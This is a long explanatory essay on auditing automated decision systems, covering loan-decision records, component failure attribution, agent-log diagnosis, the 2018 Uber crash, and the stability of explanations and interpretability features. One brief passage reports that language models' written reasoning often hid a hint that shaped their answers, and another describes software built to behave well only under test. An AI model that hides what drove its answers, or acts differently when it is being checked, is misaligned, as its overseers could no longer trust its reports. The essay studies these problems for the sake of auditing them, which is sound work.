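A bank that decides 2,000 applications a day and logs 50 details of each produces 100,000 entries daily. Kroll and colleagues expect that people who tried to audit their own decisions would be overwhelmed.

People can use the records without reading all of them. An officer handling a complaint needs to read only one applicant's 50 entries, and a simple program can check every record for a cut-off other than 60. Singh and colleagues suggest also letting the records trigger actions, such as blocking expired data. Automatic checks find only the problems that somebody anticipated, so a bank should also have people read a random sample of complete records, including some from applicants who never complained.

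### Cases that tests miss

Tests can easily miss rare failures. If an auditor tries 3,000 randomly chosen applications and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, since a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of producing no errors in the test ((1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For a lender with 500,000 applicants a year, that rate would mean errors for about 500 people. Few people are paid quarterly, so a sample might include hardly any of them. If the bank has always refused such people, it also has no repayment records that could show the refusals were wrong.

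A system may also perform well only when it is being tested. Kroll and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which designed engine software to defeat emissions tests. A cryptographic commitment would prove that the company sold the same software that the regulator tested, but not that the software behaved the same way on the road.

For some properties, a mathematical proof can replace testing. Software verification, which aircraft makers already use, can prove that a program will never do a certain thing, whatever the input. A bank could verify that its software always sends applicants with fewer than six pay dates a year to an officer. But the proof covers only what the bank specified, so somebody must first realise that infrequent pay is a problem. Complaints are one of the few ways to find out, which is a good reason to give applicants enough detail to recognise a mistake.

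### Plausible but false explanations

Supporters of records also argue that demanding explanations can do harm, because it encourages companies to supply a convincing story whether or not it is true. Mint's opinion article *It’s pointless asking AI to ‘explain’ itself* says policymakers should track and test outcomes instead. McDermid and colleagues, who favour explanation methods, still warn that people will put unjustified trust in explanations that seem more rigorous or complete than they are.

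The evidence supports this worry for some kinds of explanation. Language models' written reasoning often omitted a hint that had influenced their answer, and repeated SHAP runs gave different main reasons for the same loan applicant's result. A bank that must give a reason and has three to choose from will be tempted to pick the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The record of the decision, by contrast, can be checked by replaying the decision and seeing whether the two match.

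But the argument does not apply to a pipeline whose formulas fit on a page, because those formulas are the actual procedure. Records can also mislead. A commitment prevents later changes to a record, but it can't stop an officer from marking a file "reviewed" without opening it.

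## Whether a failure can be traced to one component

A complete record shows what each component of a pipeline received and passed on. To trace a failure to one component, an investigator also has to know what it should have passed on and whether that would have changed the result. For example, if a clerk recorded one missed payment too many for the refused applicant, correcting the figure would raise her total only to 59, so the mistake didn't cause the refusal.

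That check is quick because the number of missed payments is a matter of fact and both formulas are available. But for many learned components, nobody has a correct intermediate value to put in.

### Repairing one component at a time

People can sometimes supply the missing value. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) paid crowdworkers to do this for a system that captions photographs. The system has three components, which its developers trained separately. A visual detector lists words for what is in the photograph, drawn from a 1,000-word vocabulary, and scores each one. A language model, which never receives the photograph, turns the words into 500 candidate sentences. A reranker then compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one.

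Workers first rated the captions for 1,000 photographs on a scale from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most workers gave it a 4 or a 5, and 57.8% of the captions met that standard. Other workers then repaired the output of one component, the rest of the pipeline ran on the repaired version, and workers rated the new captions. The workers making repairs added missing objects and activities to the detector's output and removed false ones. They ​removed clumsy or nonsensical sentences from the language model's output, and they chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions.

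| Repaired component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.8% | | |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

The 18%, 3% and 27% that Nushi and colleagues report are relative gains, not the share of failures each component caused. Repairing the detector, for example, increased the number of satisfactory captions by 18%. The figures were still useful to the system's designers, who had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. The full set of repairs and ratings cost $1,850.

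This kind of experiment measures only the effects of the repairs that researchers thought to try. Workers could delete the language model's bad sentences but could not write better ones, so the 3% figure for the language model measures the value of filtering its sentences. A language model that wrote better sentences might have helped much more. For 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no suitable caption in the reranker's top ten, and reranking cannot fix those cases.

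### When a repair makes things worse

One caption in the study read "a blender sitting on top of a cake", though the photograph contained no blender. The detector listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model put the word into an implausible sentence, and the reranker picked that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues could not separate the three contributions, a problem they call entanglement, because each component did somewhat badly and how badly depended on what the others had done.

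In another case, a correct repair made the caption worse. The detector's list for a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses wrongly included "computer", and the system wrote that a teddy bear was sitting on top of a computer. After workers corrected the list, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. The language model had rated a bear in glasses as unlikely, so it added a person. Nushi and colleagues call such errors non-monotonic, because improving one component does not always improve the system's output.

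The same effect may also appear in the averages. Correcting only the activities in the detector's list lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting only the objects raised it to 69.1%, slightly more than correcting both. Differences of a point or less could be due to chance, but the workers' corrections led the language model to write captions such as "A woman holding an office".

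A lender could have the same problem. Suppose the bureau's scores have always been 20 points too low for self-employed people, and the bank's model has learned to add 2 points to their totals to compensate. If the bureau corrects its scores, every self-employed applicant gets 2 points too many until the bank retrains its model. A test that repaired only the bureau's model would therefore make the bank's decisions worse, even though the bureau's model was the faulty one.

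### Components without a specification

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) compares the captioning system with a program that prepares tax returns. One part computes income, another computes deductions, and a third writes the return. Tax rules determine the right output of each part for any input, so an engineer can check the parts separately. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the engineer traces the error to the part that computes income.

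A specification is a rule for deciding whether an output is correct for a given input. Developers turn to machine learning largely because they can't write one, so they measure how often a trained model is wrong. Those measurements don't reliably predict how often a system of several models will be wrong. If two models are each 95% accurate and make independent errors, both are right about 90% of the time. But the developers probably measured the second model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, so its accuracy on the first model's mistakes is unknown.

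Kästner and colleagues concede that ordinary software has a milder form of the problem. They describe two add-ons for a blog, one that replaces "[:weather:]" with a forecast and one that turns ":]" into a smiley face. Each works alone, but if the smiley add-on runs first, it replaces the ":]" at the end of "[:weather:]" and the weather add-on fails. Engineers who notice this conflict can write the missing rule, but they may not be able to do so when the components are learned. Kästner and colleagues wonder how anyone will reason about systems such as Baidu's Apollo, a self-driving system with 18 models, when three models are already hard to reason about.

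Partial specifications would still help. Nobody can say what the applicant's correct credit score is, but the bureau and the bank can write down that "missed" means more than 60 days late. An investigator who found the 30-day setting could then trace the unintended refusals to the bureau's change. Without that written definition, the bureau could reply that the bank should have updated its cut-off.

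### Equal blame, different repairs

Shapley values seem a natural way to divide the blame when two components are both at fault. The contributors are then repairs to components, rather than inputs as in feature attribution. Suppose the bureau and the bank each made an error that lowered the applicant's total, by 5 points each in one version of the case and by 9 points each in the other.

| Repaired | Errors of 5 points | Errors of 9 points |
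| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 52, refused | 52, refused |
| Bureau only | 57, refused | 61, granted |
| Bank only | 57, refused | 61, granted |
| Both | 62, granted | 70, granted |

Let v be 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. With errors of 5 points, a repair changes the decision only if it is made second, so each component's share is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. With errors of 9 points, a repair changes the decision only if it is made first, so each share is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The shares are identical, but an engineer with the budget for one repair should act differently in the two cases. With 5-point errors, the applicant is still refused after one repair. With 9-point errors, either repair is enough to get the loan, so the engineer can choose the cheaper one.

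One more number separates the two cases:

v(both) − v(bureau) − v(bank) + v(neither).

It is 1 when the loan needs both repairs and −1 when either repair alone is enough. Publishing the table of combinations would be better still, but its size doubles with each added component. Three components have 8 combinations of repairs, and Apollo's 18 models would have 262,144.

Nushi and colleagues published results for five of their eight combinations, which is too few to calculate the Shapley shares. The three repairs' separate gains add up to 27.5 points, and all three together gained 29.1, which suggests that the repairs helped one another slightly on average. The average could still include many photographs that needed two repairs and many others for which either of two repairs would have been enough.

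### Testing expected relations between outputs

Hand repairs require someone who knows the right answer. In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) instead look for components that behave inconsistently. They change an input in a way that should make little difference, run the pipeline on both versions, and compare each component's two outputs. Software testers call the expected relation between the outputs a metamorphic relation. For the bureau, one such relation might be that adding a middle initial to an applicant's name leaves her score unchanged.

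Chowdhury and D'Souza's main test used a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. A detector finds objects near the track, and some of these trigger a classifier, such as one that reads the limit on a speed sign. The test added artificial fog, snow and blur to the images. The detector then had to report no new objects, place the ones it still found in nearly the same position, and keep their labels. Each classifier had to give the same answer as on the original image.

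A test counts as a system failure if any component breaks a relation. A component's failure contribution is the fraction of those failures in which it broke a relation, and SETA scales the contributions so that they add up to 1. Suppose 100 tests fail. The detector breaks a relation in 80 of them, and the speed-sign classifier does in 40. Their contributions are 0.8 and 0.4, which SETA scales to ⅔ and ⅓.

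In the railway test, the detector had the highest score under all ten types of alteration listed. In fog, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. The other three classifiers never ran in fog. The scores add up to 0.85, but by definition they should add up to 1, so it is unclear exactly what they measure.

The relations can also miss failures or point to the wrong component. A detector that finds nothing in fog passes because it has reported no new objects. A component that is wrong in the same way every time also passes, so the bureau's 30-day limit would pass every test of this kind. The algorithm adds a count to any component that ran on only one version of the image. If the detector overlooks a speed sign and something else in the same test breaks a relation, the speed-sign classifier gets part of the blame, even though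 it never received the sign.

As a check, Chowdhury and D'Souza estimated the accuracy of three image classifiers from their consistency. The estimates were within two percentage points of the measured values, but the wrong classifier had the lowest estimate because the bottom two differed by only 0.16 points. Chowdhury and D'Souza call the attribution correlational, not causal. The method seems an easy way to decide which component to inspect first.

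### Finding the decisive error in a team of agents

Teams of language-model agents leave written logs, so another language model might be able to find the mistake by reading them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using 184 failed runs from 127 systems, a dataset they named Who&When. The agents had tried to answer real-world questions, for example by browsing websites and reading files.

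Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the run after someone corrects the action of agent i at step t. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

The steps before t stay the same, and the later steps adjust "to ensure correctness". If a run has several decisive mistakes, the failure is attributed to the earliest.

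Suppose one agent copies a wrong figure at step 3 and another uses a wrong formula at step 7. If correcting either mistake would be enough, both are decisive and the rule selects step 3. If the run needs both corrections, step 3 is decisive when the adjustment includes correcting the formula, and otherwise neither step is. As with the equal Shapley shares, an engineer can't tell from the label whether one repair is enough.

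Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. They judged from the logs what a correction would have done, without rerunning the systems. Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of using GPT-4o as a judge. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or did a binary search, repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the mistake.

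| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

These are averages over two kinds of system, and over tests where the judge's instructions did and did not include the right answer to the question. The best result for naming the step is less than three percentage points above guessing. Naming the agent is easier, partly because one agent may act many times in a run. A judge can therefore pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes.

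The errors partly cancel over many runs. On the one hand-crafted system in the dataset, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive mistakes most often. A developer could use this result to decide which agent to improve, but an applicant who wants to know what went wrong in her own case could not rely on it. Step accuracy also fell to almost zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

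GPT-4o is an old model by 2026 standards, and later results are better. *DeFA* (2026) reports results for the step-at-a-time method in three other set-ups, each built on a different language model. These set-ups found the correct agent in 41.3% to 46.7% of runs and the correct step in 22.3% to 27.2%. About 60% of the answers were within three steps of the right one. The comparison with 2025 is rough, because *DeFA* pools all 184 runs, while the earlier averages give equal weight to the two kinds of system. The judge still named the wrong step in more than 70% of runs, and *ReplayRCA* (2026) also describes the step accuracies reported on this dataset as low.

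### Running the correction

The labels are a weak point because they record what experts thought a correction would do. Jiale Liu and co-authors built a successor, Who&When Pro, in 2026. According to *ReCast* (2026), they inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. The decisive step is known because they inserted the error. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and runs with a single inserted error provide little evidence about failures that need two repairs.

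*ReplayRCA* scores a diagnosis by its effect rather than against a label. It restores a failed run to the point just before the suspected step, replaces the action, and lets the run continue. Because agents behave partly at random, a second attempt might succeed without any correction, so *ReplayRCA* also repeats the original action as a placebo, according to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026). If 6 of 20 reruns succeed with the original action and 15 of 20 with the corrected one, the correction raises the success rate by 45 percentage points. A single rerun could easily overstate or understate that effect.

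*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies a similar idea to every step. It draws a new action from the same agent, measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, and estimates Shapley values where steps interact. It was tested on artificial cases with known causes, so its accuracy on real failures is less certain.

*ReplayRCA* acknowledges that an effective correction need not be at the earliest cause of the failure. If a later agent could have caught the wrong figure from step 3, changing that agent's action also fixes the run. In such cases, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses preset rules that assign responsibility to the step that introduced the error rather than to steps that passed it on. This convention is reasonable, but a bank that deployed the later agent specifically to check figures might prefer to assign responsibility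 to that agent's step.

All of this requires a run that someone can restore. The websites an agent used may have changed since the failure, and its tools may hold data that the log omits. *ReplayRCA* reports that full execution traces and reproducible environments improved attribution in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). This is another reason to keep the detailed records that the last of the four views requires.

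### Incident reports from working systems

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incidents from systems with at least two interacting AI components. Of these, 97 came from public reports and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, and 53 came from anonymised company reports. They sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes, grouped by where the failure began.

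| Where the failure began | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Retrieving documents | 38 |
| Generating text | 31 |
| Using tools | 29 |
| Coordinating the components | 28 |
| Converting data between components | 24 |

At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a new embedding model, which turns text into numbers for comparison. The part that processed users' questions kept the old model, so the two sets of numbers could no longer be compared meaningfully. The retriever returned irrelevant documents, and the generator wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained. Both embedding models worked as their makers intended, and the failure came from using them together.

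About half of the incidents (51%) were silent, meaning the system passed its health checks but gave wrong answers. People took 4.2 days on average to notice silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In 22% of incidents, the outputs had a valid format but the wrong meaning.

Paul and Nandy included an incident only if it had a documented root cause, so their collection contains no failures that engineers gave up on. It therefore can't show how often people manage to trace a failure to a component, and it may over-represent causes that are easy to find. The company reports also came from a small number of organisations, and most of the open-source ones concerned two popular frameworks.

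At least one example also looks wrong. Paul and Nandy write that a threshold of 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 when it passed between two programming languages, and that a test for exact equality then failed. In the standard 64-bit format that both languages use, the two are the same number, so the test would have succeeded. The real incident may have involved a different value, but the apparent error is a reason to treat the other details with some caution.

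Paul and Nandy also inserted faults into a test system with six components. Quality checks between components caught 73% of the silent failures, and strict format rules for exchanged data prevented 92% of the conversion failures. They inserted one fault for each of their 23 failure modes, so the experiment covered only problems already described.

### Reconstructing the 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets them out in a table, shortened here:

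| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and next lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
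| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Holds back braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently |

The perception component detected the woman early but never classified her as a pedestrian. The prediction component used an object's past positions to work out where it was going, but discarded them whenever the classification changed. Each time her label changed, the system treated her as a new object with no history of movement. A wrong label that stayed the same would not have erased that history, so a full explanation of the bad predictions needs both the changing labels and the discarded history.

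The rules for braking were a third problem. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent stops, so the system waited one second after it recognised an emergency. If it then could not avoid a collision by braking at its limit of 7 metres per second squared, it only slowed gently and alerted the operator. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

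The recorded speeds and positions allow a rough estimate of what each repair might have done on its own. To stop from speed v within distance d, a car must brake at v²/2d. At 3.9 seconds, the car was travelling at 20 metres per second, about 74 metres from the point of impact. With a correct prediction at that moment, it would have needed to brake at only 20²/(2 × 74), or 2.7 metres per second squared. At 1.2 seconds, it had about 22 metres left and needed more than 8 metres per second squared, which was above the limit. Repairing the prediction alone could therefore have prevented the crash, while removing the one-second delay alone would probably only have made the car hit at a lower speed.

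The operator could also have prevented the crash. She was looking at her phone until about a second before impact, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the impact. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

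The investigators could reconstruct this much because the system logged readable, timestamped intermediate results, and because Uber supplied the data and a playback of the sensor recordings. The system had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Its log shows each change of label, but the labels alone don't show why the classifier mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle.

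## Whether an explanation survives retraining

Suppose the bank retrains its model on the same data with a new random seed. The new model is just as accurate and also refuses the applicant, but the explanation the bank gave her for the old model may not hold for the new one.

Researchers have tested whether explanations change when a step is repeated, but they repeat different steps, and people often cite the results as if the step were the same. Some researchers retrain the model. Others leave the model unchanged and either retrain a tool that explains it or repeat a search for the part of the model that produces some behaviour. Explanations of two retrained models may differ because the models work differently, but if two runs of a tool give different results for the same unchanged model, the difference comes from the tool.

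### Retraining the model

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) trained 200 models to tell news articles from opinion pieces, each starting from CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million weights. Every run used the same 8,000 articles but a different random seed, which determined the starting weights of the last layers, the order of the articles, and which neurons the training procedure temporarily switched off.

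They then selected 100 models with accuracies between 95.0% and 95.7%. A test on 1,000 articles can't show that any of these is better than another. To explain the models, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network until every word has a share of it. The method is deterministic, so any differences between the explanations had to come from the models.

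The researchers compared explanations of texts that the models classified alike. They measured agreement by correlation, where 1 means identical explanations and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.13 for one short news text and 0.38 for another. In a further example, three models correctly classified an excerpt as news. Two gave most weight to punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses, and the third to nouns such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". A reader would reasonably take these as two different accounts of how to recognise a news article.

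The correlations come from only two texts, so they show that explanations can vary a great deal but not how much they usually do. All 200 runs began with the same pre-trained weights, and models trained from scratch might differ more.

Bogaert and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on 19 features of the text, such as its share of adjectives and quotation marks. Training on the same articles always produces the same weights, whatever the random seed, so the explanation of a given article never changed. Training on different articles can still change the weights. The regression was also less accurate than CamemBERT. Its accuracy was only 88.9%, and adding features taken from CamemBERT's explanations raised it, but not to CamemBERT's level.

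### Why some tasks give steadier explanations

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, asked what makes explanations more or less stable. They trained 200 models for each task, kept 100 of equivalent accuracy, and compared each model's explanation of a text with the average of the others:

score = (1/m) Σ corr(eᵢ, ē₋ᵢ).

Here eᵢ is the explanation from model i, ē₋ᵢ is the average explanation from the other m − 1 models, and the sum is over all m models.

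These scores are higher than correlations between individual models because averaging cancels much of the noise. If every pair of models correlates at r and m is large, the score is about √r. The 0.38 from the French news text would become roughly 0.6 on this scale, and a score of 0.7 means two individual models correlate at only about 0.5.

The easiest task used ten-word sentences that contained either "John" or "James". All the models classified them perfectly, and the explanations were almost identical, with nearly all the weight on the name. When the researchers shuffled the words in every sentence, agreement between the explanations fell slightly, and the drop was statistically significant for nearly all of the 80 texts they compared.

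Replacing "James" with a random word had a larger effect. The models still made no mistakes, because they could check whether "John" was present. But for sentences without "John", the score fell to around 0.7. The explanation method can give weight only to words in the text, and here the reason for the classification was a missing word. A lender could have the same problem with a language model that refuses an applicant because her letter never mentions a regular wage. No word in the letter is the reason for the refusal, so the words that an explanation highlights may depend heavily on the seed.

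The largest difference in stability was between two realistic tasks. Explanations were more stable when the models told astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts, which they did with 99.8% accuracy, than in the French news task, where accuracy was about 96%. Loncour and colleagues suggest this is because the two fields use such different words. That is plausible, but the news articles were also more than twice as long, in another language, and classified by a different base model, so the experiment can't separate these possible causes.

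If their suggestion is right, loan decisions are a hard case, because usually no single entry is enough to predict whether someone will repay, and several combinations of entries predict it about equally well.

Explanations of the same model can also differ between explanation methods. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) applied five methods to models of students in online courses. The methods disagreed systematically about the same students and models, and the educators she consulted disagreed about which explanations to trust. If a bank changes its explanation software in the same week that it retrains its model, it won't know which change altered its refusal letters.

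### Retraining the tool on an unchanged model

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to split a model's internal activity into features, which they use to describe what the model represents. Some hope to list every feature in a model. A safety auditor with such a list could check whether the model represents something it shouldn't, such as an applicant's religion.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether such a list is unique. They trained autoencoders on the same activity from the same language model, in the same order, and changed only the seed. Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that writes it back into the model's activity. The researchers paired the features of two autoencoders twice, once by detecting direction and once by writing direction, each time making the paired directions as similar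 as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees between the paired directions.

When autoencoders with 131,000 features were trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between training runs. For autoencoders with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an average autoencoder's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

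Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted quite well when it would be active. The feature paired with it in the second autoencoder responded to stray characters inside longer words. An auditor who used only the second autoencoder might conclude that the model has no feature for such citations.

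So failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Finding one is stronger evidence that the model has it, especially if changing the feature alters the model's output in the expected way. An auditor who finds a feature for religion has something to investigate even if the feature doesn't appear in the next run.

### What the unstable features contribute

The 30% figure counts every feature equally. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked how much the unstable features matter. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. They found that 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared at least 95% of the time, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared at most 5% of the time.

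On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 30%, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller model and far fewer features, and compared only the writing directions.

The researchers then compared the effects of removing stable and unstable features. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more harm to both the reconstruction of the model's activity and the model's prediction of the next word. Automatic descriptions of unstable features also used the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, which more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles.

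This is reassuring for someone summarizing what a layer does, but less so for an investigator explaining a single case. A rarely active feature has little effect on average performance, but it could still decide the outcome on the few inputs that activate it.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs lie in much the same region of the model's activity space. Two autoencoders can find different features that together cover the same set of directions, just as two surveyors can map the same flat field using different axes, one with axes pointing north and east and the other with axes pointing northeast and southeast.

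To test whether crowded directions could cause the observed instability, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowded directions are enough to cause instability, though the researchers note that it doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

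The type of autoencoder also makes a difference:

| Type | Features active at once | Share of activity reconstructed | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, reconstruct the most activity but have the most unstable features. Older ReLU autoencoders have hardly any unstable features but miss more of what the model represents. Reporting only stability could therefore make a less complete description look better. The trade-off may be avoidable, since Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable autoencoder by pooling recurring features from many runs, and it reconstructed the activity about as well.

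Testing for stability can also catch features that have plausible descriptions but don't reflect anything the model learned. In one experiment, autoencoders were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Their features could still get high scores for how well a written description matched them, but almost none were stable.

### Fifteen features or 131,000

One recent result seems to contradict the 30% figure. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder five times on a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, and an average of 93.3% of the features matched between runs.

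That autoencoder had only 15 features, so 93.3% means that 14 of them matched. It also worked on the average activity within each sentence, because the aim was to sort a model's written reasoning into broad types of step. The result fits Paulo and Belrose's earlier finding that smaller autoencoders agree more, and suggests that a short list of broad categories can be reproducible even when a long list of fine ones is not.

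The amount of training data also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or fragments of words). In one set-up, on the language model Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens preserved most of the model's ability to predict the next word, but only 2% of the features matched the reference by the strict rule that Paulo and Belrose used. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

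These figures may make the method look better than it is. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched features have the same index number in both autoencoders. That would be very unlikely if the runs had started from independent random weights, so they probably shared a seed. Runs with different seeds might agree less. Either way, good reconstruction doesn't show that another run would find the same features.

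### Searching for a circuit again

A circuit is a part of a neural network that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. One way to find a circuit is to run the model on a normal prompt and on an altered one that lacks the crucial information. The researcher then replaces the signal in one connection at a time with the signal from the altered run, and leaves the connection out of the circuit if the output hardly changes. Even for the same trained model, the resulting circuit can depend on the prompts, the order in which connections are tested and how much the output must change for a connection to be kept.

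Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a simple copying task in which a model given a prompt like "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D". They used four sets of words, from rare to very common, and a mixed set. They searched for a circuit three times with each set in each of five Pythia models of different sizes, which gave 75 circuits.

The researchers measured overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 55 of them shared, have an overlap of 55/145, or 0.38. The researchers found about this much overlap in the largest model when they repeated the search with new words of the same frequency. When the words came from different frequency sets, the overlap was 0.37.

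The slightly lower overlap between sets was statistically reliable, and circuits for rare words were larger in four of the five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether these differences meant that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. They took the connections that appeared only in the circuits for one set of words and added them to the connections common to all the sets. This improved performance on the other words 81% to 97% as much as on that set's own words. The researchers call this "phantom specialization".

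The connections found for every set of words were not enough on their own, recovering only 14% of the circuits' accuracy in the largest model. But the connections found for most of the sets recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. A network can have several routes for the same signal, and each search may keep a different one. If so, keeping only the connections that every search found removes routes the computation needs. The strict filter that keeps a statement about inputs only if every good model supports it could discard something important for the same reason.

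Failing to find specialisation would mean little if the tests could never detect it, so the researchers trained small models on a task that required copying from the prompt after one cue and using a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, directly removing components had confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The tests detected the difference in all six, but they could still miss very small effects in the Pythia models, or specialisation inside a single component.

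A loose test can also make an incomplete circuit look complete. A common test keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### When the prompts change

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish several reasons why circuit results vary. One is that a new sample of prompts from the same source can give a different circuit. They attribute part of this variation to how EAP-IG, a popular method, scores connections. EAP-IG moves the input in small steps from the altered prompt to the normal one, averages the output's sensitivity to a signal across those steps, and multiplies the average by the signal's total change.

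Suppose a signal stays constant in the first of two steps, when the output's sensitivity to it is 5, and rises by 2 in the second, when the sensitivity is 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average sensitivity, which gives a score of 2 × (5 + 1)/2 = 6. But the signal didn't change while the sensitivity was high, so its effect was only 5 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. Wu and co-authors' method, CEAP, multiplies the change in each step by the sensitivity in that step, so its score is 2. In their tests, the circuits CEAP found from different samples overlapped at least as much as those EAP-IG found, and often more.

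Better scoring did not remove the variation from rewording the prompts. When GPT-2 small had to choose a singular or plural verb, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups by sentence pattern. Circuits overlapped a lot within each group but shared almost nothing with those in the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different patterns, and that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

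The copying experiment calls for some caution about that conclusion, since circuits that look different can do the same job. But the overlap here was far lower, which makes separate mechanisms more plausible. Running the circuit for one sentence pattern on prompts that follow the other would test this directly.

Some of the variation comes from the measure of quality. Wu and colleagues divide the circuit's error by the size of the effect in the full model. For a prompt with an error of 0.1 and a full effect of 0.5, the result is 0.2. For a prompt with the same error but a full effect of only 0.02, the result is 5, even though the circuit is no worse.

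### Every explanation of a small network

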